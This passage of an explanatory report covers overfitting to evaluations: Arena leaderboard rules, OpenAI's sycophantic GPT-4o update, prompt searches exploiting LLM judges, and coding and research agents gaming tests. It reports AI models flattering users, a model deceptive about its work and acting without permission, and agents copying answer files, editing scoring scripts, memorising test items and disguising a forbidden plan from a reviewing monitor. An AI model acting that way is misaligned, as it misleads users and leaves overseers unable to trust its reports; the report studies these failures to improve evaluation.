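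If a developer releases a model that it has tested in private, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many. LMArena had proposed 2,000 in its 2025 reply, but only for developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The mark is a useful warning, particularly because private tests can end after 1,000 votes. With so few votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

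Other rules address the problem Maverick exposed. A developer can have a model ranked shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The model must also become publicly available within two weeks of the score's publication and remain available for at least 30 days.

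Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer version of the policy, keeps these rules and tightens some conditions on public access. It also drops a sentence from the April version that allowed developers to choose the system prompt for a public model's test.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on the number of variants each company could test, a ban on withdrawing scores, and publication of the results for every variant. Neither version of the policy includes any of these. A developer can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive users' conversations with them, and use what it learns to prepare the next batch. It does not have to tell the public how many variants it tried.

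## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot Arena collects votes on a site that no developer controls, but a company can also collect preferences from its own users by running an A/B test, in which a small group gets a new version while everyone else keeps the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI ran A/B tests on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The test users liked it, and OpenAI released it despite the doubts of some of its expert testers. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right.

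### How OpenAI assembled and checked the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the main account of the procedure. For an update, developers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it for launch. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data.

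*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes an earlier stage of selection. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

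| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |
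| Expert spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model comes across in long hands-on use | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

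The two accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the problem. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific objection about behaviour that its own published guidelines discouraged.

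### From launch to rollback

OpenAI acknowledged that it had to choose between positive test results and its experts' subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained about the update. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange: a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

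A/B tests mostly record immediate reactions, which may explain why users disliked a model that similar users had just preferred in one. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first but find it irritating after many repetitions. Flattery is also hard to recognise from a single conversation. Someone whose business plan gets high praise may believe it until they see on social media that a plainly bad idea got the same praise.

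Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said some users found the new personality creative and even inspiring, particularly for brainstorming. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user liked the tone of an accurate answer or liked an answer because it was falsely reassuring.

### How the new reward changed the training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once. These cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

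total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k·r_k

Each r is one signal's score, and each w is that signal's weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in the weights can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 points, so training discourages it. If the split becomes 60% and 40%, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 points, so training encourages it. A model could therefore become much more sycophantic even though no one had asked for flattery and every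 signal still measured the same thing.

Testing the changes one at a time could easily miss this. In the same example, one change that moves five points of weight away from the primary signal still leaves flattery with a penalty of 0.25, but three such changes together give it a reward of 0.05. Each change would look safe on its own, and OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial individually.

### A release gate with the same taste

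The training explains why the model flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it. The A/B tests acted as a release gate, a check that a model has to pass before launch, and they measured user approval, as the new reward had. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the A/B tests.

For example, suppose users would choose the new model's answers over the old model's only 48% of the time if neither flattered them, but flattery raises this to 53%. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the result is six standard errors above an even split. The company can be confident that users prefer the new model but would be wrong to conclude that its answers are better. As on Chatbot Arena, more votes would reduce random error but not the bias from tastes that voters share.

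Such a gate is weaker than its past record suggests, because training on approval tends to remove the faults that users dislike and to preserve or create those they like. Suppose an approval test catches 80% of the faults users dislike but only 5% of those they like. If nine in ten faults are of the disliked kind, the test catches 72.5% of all faults. If training on approval reverses the proportions, the same test catches only 12.5%. A team that trusted the test because of its past record would have little warning of the drop.

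The reward and the gate did not match exactly, because the A/B tests also included side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and it provides different evidence from a thumbs-up. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people also come back to a chatbot that makes them feel brilliant, so this measure added little protection against flattery.

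Only the expert spot checks picked up the problem, and they were also the only check that didn't rely on fixed tests or users' approval. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule these checks. That seems right for this update. It is less clear how much weight testers' objections deserve in general, because that depends on how often they also object to updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI hasn't given a figure.

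### How much each cause contributed

Neither account shows how much of the flattery came from training and how much from choosing HH over the other candidates. Selection couldn't have created the flattery, but it could have picked the most flattering candidate. If all the finalists had been trained with the thumbs reward at similar strength, they may all have been sycophantic, and choosing among them would have made little difference. If HH was unusually sycophantic, the A/B tests led OpenAI to make the one bad candidate out of several the default model for hundreds of millions of people. Scoring the rejected finalists for sycophancy or retraining HH without the thumbs reward would help settle the question.

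There is some evidence that training had a large effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined HH after the launch and decided that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, where it called its findings an early assessment and said that several changes may have played a part. It added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

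OpenAI described the version it restored, a March version known as GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI said it introduced the additional thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward can't explain GG's flattery. Earlier training methods, earlier A/B tests or both may have been responsible.

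OpenAI didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Measured gains therefore influenced both the original launch and the choice of a replacement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which had continued for weeks or months. HH was available for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have solved the wider problem.

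### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative objections, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to spot checks, let some users volunteer for early testing, and publish more about each update.

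The evaluations followed within months. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results from a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better. The most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

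Measuring sycophancy directly is a clear improvement on asking whether users were pleased. But OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores as evidence of success. The system card doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training and reported scores. If so, the model could have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects while keeping others. A Stanford lab and Common Sense Media separately found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, which is reassuring but concerns a narrower question.

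OpenAI has since begun testing for faults that nobody thought to measure. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then estimate how often known faults occur, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The method does not depend on whether users liked the replies. In a retrospective test, it would have found a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

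The forecasts can still be badly wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the simulation underestimated the same fault in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. The simulation also replaces only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user and a flattering model encourage each other over a long conversation. The graders are language models too, and can have their own biases.

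### Whether objections have since blocked a release

Other developments make it harder to tell how much influence expert testers now have. In August 2025, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 researchers in Model Behavior into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. This may let them correct problems earlier, but they now report to the head of the group whose models they assess. Commercial pressure also continued. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year-end.

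In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's wellbeing advisers had opposed it unanimously. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* also reports that OpenAI's age-detection system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, which was a strong reason to delay regardless of anyone's instincts. Adult mode was also a product feature, not a model that had outperformed other candidates in a comparison.

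A closer parallel came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives her reasons. On alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

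This is good evidence that OpenAI will now hold back a more capable model because of how it behaves. But poor test results supported the researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas in April 2025 the test results were good and the testers had only their own impressions to set against them. There is still no clear public example of OpenAI keeping its promise to block a launch in that harder situation.

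## Automated search over prompts and agent code against a judge

In most of the cases so far, people decided what to try next, but language models can now do this too. A model writes a prompt or a program, an automatic test scores it, and a model reads the results and writes the next version. A coding agent can finish a round in a minute or two, so the number of rounds depends on the computing budget instead of people's time. The judge's preferences can accumulate when each round builds on the last winner, so more rounds could make overfitting to the judge much worse.

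### One round of the loop

ProTeGi, a method for improving prompts automatically, shows how such a loop works. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, used it on questions from Swiss law exams. A task model answers the questions by following a prompt, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. Only the prompt changes. Each round has four steps:

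1. The task model uses the current prompt to answer 60 practice questions, four times each, and the judge scores the answers.
2. The optimiser picks out the answers that scored lower than the original prompt's answers to the same questions.
3. A model studies these failures and the judge's feedback, writes a criticism of the prompt, and rewrites the prompt to fix the problem.
4. The judge scores the new version on 240 other questions, again with four answers each. The prompt with the highest average goes on to the next round.

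The written criticism is called a textual gradient because, like a gradient in training, it indicates a direction for the next change, although it is not calculated from the judge's score. Six rounds require at least 7,200 graded answers.

The third step guides the search by using the judge's objections as well as each prompt's average score. The judge's preferences can therefore pass directly into the next prompt, much as they passed into the imagined support team's training data through its engineer.

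### Legal answers for a lenient and a strict judge

Elganayni and colleagues took questions from LEXam, a benchmark of 2,841 open exam questions in German and English. They used 300 for tuning and kept 2,541 for the final test. For each of four task models, they ran the search once with Qwen3-32B as the judge, which tends to grade leniently, and once with DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. Then they had each judge score the prompts tuned with the other judge. The table shows the gains over LEXam's original prompt, in percentage points.

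| Task model | Tuned for Qwen, scored by Qwen | Tuned for Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned for DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned for DeepSeek, scored by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every tuned prompt beat the original under both judges. The test questions were new and each average score had a standard error of about half a point, so luck with the questions explains little of the improvement. The second judge is a check for overfitting, because a gain that came only from matching one judge's preferences should disappear under a different judge.

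Prompts tuned for the strict judge gained an average of 4.2 points under that judge and 3.1 under the lenient one, a drop of about a quarter. Prompts tuned for the lenient judge gained an average of 5.7 points under that judge and 6.7 under the strict one. This increase depends on Qwen3-235B, which gained 12 points under the strict judge. Without that model, the average gain falls from 5.4 points under the lenient judge to 4.9 under the strict one. Even so, for three of the four task models, the prompt tuned for the lenient judge scored higher under the strict judge than the prompt tuned for the strict judge did.

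The prompts suggest why. DeepSeek's criticism was mostly about things an answer should have left out, and the search turned it into prohibitions. One prompt included the instruction to "Avoid procedural tangents unless explicitly pertinent" and a rule about the taxation of general partnerships. Another named particular articles of the criminal code. Such details would be useless for most exam questions. Qwen's criticism was more often about omissions, and it led to general plans for an answer, such as first deciding whether a question is about Swiss law, a comparison between legal systems, or philosophy, then choosing a structure to match.

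Elganayni and colleagues recommend tuning prompts with lenient judges, arguing that these judges accept a wider range of good answers and so encourage habits that other judges also value. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. They ran only one search for each combination of judge and task model, so a lucky rewrite could account for some of the differences. They also used only two judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, so they can't separate the effect of leniency from other differences between them.

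The results also don't establish how much the legal advice improved, because both judges could have the same bias. The researchers reviewed ten of the questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were longer than the originals, and the judges didn't penalise the extra length even when they mentioned it. Lawyers would need to compare a random sample of answers, without knowing which prompt produced them, to determine whether the reasoning improved or the judges just favoured longer answers.

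Combining judges during the search did not help much. When Elganayni and colleagues tuned a prompt for Qwen3-32B using the lowest score from a group of judges, its combined score rose by 0.79 points. The prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge alone and lost 0.78 with the strict one. They attribute the result to conflicting feedback, because the judges penalised opposite kinds of mistake.

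### Prompts that compete in duels

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with more judges. Their method, PDO, uses two prompts to answer the same question and has a judge pick the better answer. A pool of 50 prompts contains 1,225 pairs, too many to compare thoroughly, so PDO mostly compares pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

If one prompt has beaten another W times and lost L times, the optimiser models the first prompt's chance of winning their next duel with a Beta(W + 1, L + 1) distribution. After six wins and two losses, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.14. After 60 wins and 20 losses, the standard deviation is 0.05. The optimiser draws random values from these distributions, selects a prompt that beats many rivals in the draw, and matches it against a strong rival that the prompt hasn't yet clearly beaten. It occasionally rewrites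 the current leader and adds the new version to the pool.

In the main experiments, the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the prompts and judged the duels. It also gave the final marks, from 1 to 5, on MS MARCO, a set of questions with reference answers. A prompt could therefore have won because it led to answers that Llama marks highly, even if other judges would not. To check, Wu and colleagues took ten random prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, a rival method that also searches with an LLM judge. They then had four other models mark the same saved answers to one category of questions.

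| Final judge | PDO | SPO | PDO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (used in the search) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead under every judge, and its average lead under the four outside judges was 0.15. Most of the original lead was therefore not specific to the Llama judge. However, both methods had searched with that judge, so if they overfitted to it equally, the difference between their scores would not show it.

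Ten volunteers compared the two methods' answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the answers differently. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer Llama had scored higher. This supports the ranking of the two methods, though 20 questions are too few to rule out a modest bias.

Tests with answer keys provide stronger evidence that the prompts were better. Among methods that searched without an answer key, PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 sets of multiple-choice reasoning problems. On puzzles about who is lying, it reached 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method.

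These tests also show where such a search fails. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry problem, the Llama judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a trial with 20 fixed prompts, the search found the best one by the fourth round when the judge had access to the prompts' true accuracy. With Llama as the judge, the search's choice stayed between sixth and eighth place, and more rounds would not have made up for the judge's errors. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct geometry answer 87% of the time, and replacing Llama with it led to a more accurate prompt than SPO's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a style that the judge tends to choose.

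### An optimiser that found the judge's keywords

That happened in a system for reviewing commercial contracts that Wahi ran for several months and described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). One model diagnoses the reviewing agent's failures, a second drafts a change to the agent's prompt, and a third comments on the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change and reruns the tests.

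For each clause, the compliance tests separately check whether the agent correctly classified it as a violation, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation matches a human reviewer's. An LLM judge makes the last check. The optimiser found that this judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so it made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

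A developer who looked only at the explanation score would have seen a huge improvement. Precision, which didn't depend on the judge's opinion of the wording, showed that the agent had become no better at its task. Nothing in the earlier changes had pointed the optimiser towards keywords. It found them because adding vocabulary raised the score more easily than improving the analysis did.

The size of the jump needs some caution. Each compliance suite has fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 could produce both percentages, so the two runs may not have scored the same cases. Some of the original failures may also have been unfair. In one example, the agent and a human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

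New test cases marked by the same judge would not have exposed the trick. The same problem limits one of Wahi's more encouraging results, in which an optimisation run on the largest suite raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are decent evidence that the new prompt hadn't memorised the training cases. But an LLM judge marked both groups, so the gains don't show how much of the improvement came from better contract work.

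### Six attempts to repair the judge

The obvious remedy is to improve the judge, and Wahi tried this on a different task, grading software quality on a five-point scale. A loop compared the judge's grades for 54 repositories with reference grades and revised the judge's instructions. The table shows the number of repositories whose grades matched exactly, converted from percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
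|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each grade | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the grade for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the grade for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the grade | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it left the rubric's wording unchanged. An LLM writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the grade first can then write reasons to fit it. If the judge has to write its reasons first, they can influence the grade. Wahi argues that a judge can misapply or ignore a rubric's advice but can't avoid a required order of output. One judge had praised code that silently discarded every error as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would not have helped.

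The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The new order gained five exact matches over round 5 but only three over the original rubric. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the gain probably wasn't random variation in the judge's output. It could still depend on which repositories happened to be in the test.

Senior engineers supplied the reference grades for only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to agree with the engineers graded the other 39, so most of the table measures one model's agreement with another. The final judge matched 80% of the grades in a 15-repository subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% across all 54. If the engineers graded those same 15, the judge matched 12 of their grades and 16 of the model's 39. The drop could mean that the repairs had overfitted to the 15, that the model's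 grades were less reliable, or both.

In an early version of the repair loop, the optimiser deleted the rubric and left a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing grades in the required format, and the testing program filled in a 3 wherever a grade was missing. These constant 3s were closer to the reference grades than the judge's real grades had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder as the best version.

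Wahi's system now runs simple mechanical checks that a judge's approval can't override. In about 50 rounds, these checks and the repeated tests rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of those, but they then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Such checks can catch a missing rubric, but not a judge that gives credit for the right vocabulary as if it were good reasoning. Wahi lists the judge's rigidity about wording as a problem with no mechanical solution.

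### Coding agents and a Quran-recitation matcher

Coding agents can rewrite a whole program instead of a prompt, which gives them more ways to raise a score. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two of them to build part of an app for people who are memorising the Quran. The program receives an error-prone speech transcript and has to work out which verses the user recited, divide the text between them, and reject recordings that aren't recitation. Its score adds three kinds of error, so lower is better:

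score = detection error + splitting error + rejection error

A program that rejects everything scores 2.0. The formula compares the output with reviewed labels, so there is no LLM judge whose preferences an agent could exploit. The same is true of the Delft classifiers.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. They were told to make one change at a time, measure the result, and keep the change only if the score improved.

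In the first study, where lower scores were better, Codex averaged 0.007, about a tenth of Claude's 0.078. All six runs had reached much the same algorithm, and after 13 experiments, when Claude's runs had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. It then gained most of its final lead by writing answers to particular recordings into its program. One program contained a garbled transcript and the verse it came from. Each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 fixed verse numbers, while Claude's contained none.

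The researchers had made overfitting easy. They scored the agents on the same 258 recordings the agents could see, and the error report printed the correct verses after each mistake. The instructions didn't forbid memorising answers, so Codex was overfitting to the test items without breaking a rule.

In the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the agents see 151 recordings and kept 107 hidden. They told both agents about the hidden set, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated each run from the others. They wrote down in advance that they expected Codex to lose much more than Claude when moving to the hidden recordings, and Codex's lead to shrink or reverse.

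| Average result in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Hidden recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Hidden recordings, detection and splitting only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The predictions seem to hold on the full score, where Codex's average loss on the hidden recordings was about 4.5 times Claude's. But one Codex run accepted one of the only two hidden recordings that weren't recitation, which added 0.5 to that run's loss. Without that mistake, Codex's average loss was 0.065, not much more than Claude's 0.052.

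The researchers had expected Codex's solution not to transfer, yet its core algorithm for detection and splitting did better on hidden recordings than Claude's. Codex's runs were also more consistent, since Claude's best run was practically as good as Codex's best but its other two were clearly worse. The extra experiments that had pushed Codex's visible score so low apparently did no harm, though they may not have helped either. Each agent had three runs, so the results are evidence about these programs rather than about Claude and Codex in general.

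The second study also eliminated the fixed verse numbers from Codex's programs. The researchers made all their changes at once, so it isn't clear which one was responsible. The best program scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the app's existing software, and the developers now use the new program in the app. Because it was chosen by its score on the hidden recordings, that score may look slightly better than it should, but luck can't explain a tenfold difference.

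### When an agent breaks the rules of the test

Codex's memorised verses and Wahi's keyword preamble both raised a score without improving the product, but neither required cheating. In the contract system, the agent submitted its explanations normally and the judge rated them higher. An agent can also cheat to raise its score, by reading the answers, changing the scoring program or reporting only favourable results.

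This happened in Wahi's system before the tests ran in isolation. Agents searched their folders, found saved results that contained the expected answers, and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on contract questions, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. A badly written test case revealed the cheating, because it required the agent to call an ordinary full stop a fatal violation, and no honest analysis could have passed it. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

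Poorly organised projects make this kind of behaviour more likely. In a pilot for Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, an agent received scientific papers with their original code and data and tried to improve the published results. On 5 of the 12 tasks, it engaged in severe evaluation gaming:

- It reported results for only a favourable part of the test set.
- It used information from the test set to choose a model or its settings.
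- It changed the scoring script or invented a different measure.
- It wrote the final outputs directly into the code or copied predictions from earlier runs.

The researchers point out that such behaviour doesn't require malicious intent. Many of the original projects had no clear definition of the measure or no fixed split between training and test data, so the agent sometimes had to decide what counted as a valid result.

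They then rebuilt the tasks with verified baselines and hid the test data. One agent improved the model, a second ran the submitted model on the hidden data, and a third audited the runs for misconduct. Across 20 benchmarks, the auditors flagged none of the runs. That result is more reassuring because auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. On every benchmark, the best of the four agents tested beat the published result, by 1.1% to 64.4%. Those margins include some luck because they come from the best of four agents.

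Isolation works against cheating because it removes the agent's access to the answers and the scoring program. It would not have stopped the keyword preamble, which scored highly under the judge's standards without that access. To detect this kind of problem, a developer needs a measure that doesn't share the judge's biases.

It isn't always clear what counts as breaking the rules. In the Quran project, one Codex run used a shared code history to read a Claude run's unfinished solution, and on two occasions Claude runs saved notes for future runs. No instruction had forbidden either. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project with no access to earlier work.

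### Automated alignment researchers on unseen tests

The most thorough test of what carries over from an automated search is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small open models. For each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

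The agents aimed to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

fraction of gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. This made it harder to win by exploiting a weakness in a single test. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

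Each of these figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. As a rough guide, if all 150 methods were equally good and scored around 50% on four benchmarks of 200 questions each, the best-of-n formula would predict an overstatement of about nine percentage points of the gap. That could be a large part of the smallest gains but only a small part of the largest.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three ways that the agents' search had not used. The first test used an unseen benchmark for each of the ten failures, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks differed more than others from those used in the search. For harmful requests, the unseen benchmark had a different family of attacks and a different grader, but for power-seeking it was another set of games from the benchmark that the agents had been optimising.

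The researchers then used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it no longer gave an independent measure of the winner. They next tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, talks with the model being tested, and looks for bad behaviour. They did not use Petri's results to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

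Finally, they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements largely held up. This is good evidence that the search had found more than quirks of its benchmarks. Optimising for several benchmarks together seems to have mattered, because a search using only one did not produce a result that generalised.

Petri scores also depend on the judge's preferences, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both ran and judged the conversations, is from the same model family as the agents that designed the methods. The agents weren't allowed to train the small models on Claude's answers, so a direct transfer of Claude's style is unlikely. But a method could still have moved the models towards a view of safe behaviour that Claude models share.

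The search score also didn't always predict the Petri result. In two extra searches, the agents could use only methods that an LLM judge considered novel. The winning novel methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks that guided the search. But on Petri, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on the power-seeking evaluation and worse on the sycophancy evaluation.

Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops appear in the paper's appendix, although Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The researchers had intended to reject methods that harmed capabilities, but with only 200 IFEval questions, their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A search under a rule like this can select methods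 that cause declines too small to detect reliably.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed it. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues didn't use any flagged attempts as their reported methods.

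In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent used Petri to guide its search, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result shows that the search could improve the Petri score, but a different evaluation would be needed to measure how much of that improvement carries over beyond Petri.

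All these results concern failures that researchers already know how to measure. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, while the version on Anthropic's blog had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much important alignment work is hard to supervise, and that automated research on it could contain systematic errors that both people and AI reviewers miss. Developers may have no unseen benchmark to reveal such errors, and could become confident that a model is safe when it isn't.

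## Alignment tests kept back for choosing between trained models

Developers can keep a benchmark unseen by leaving it out of training and using it only to accept or reject finished models. They could do this with alignment tests, such as tests of whether a model deceives users. Rejecting models that fail a test is still a form of selection, but in March 2025 alignment researchers began debating an argument that it differs in kind from training models to pass the test.

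### Rejecting models instead of training them to pass

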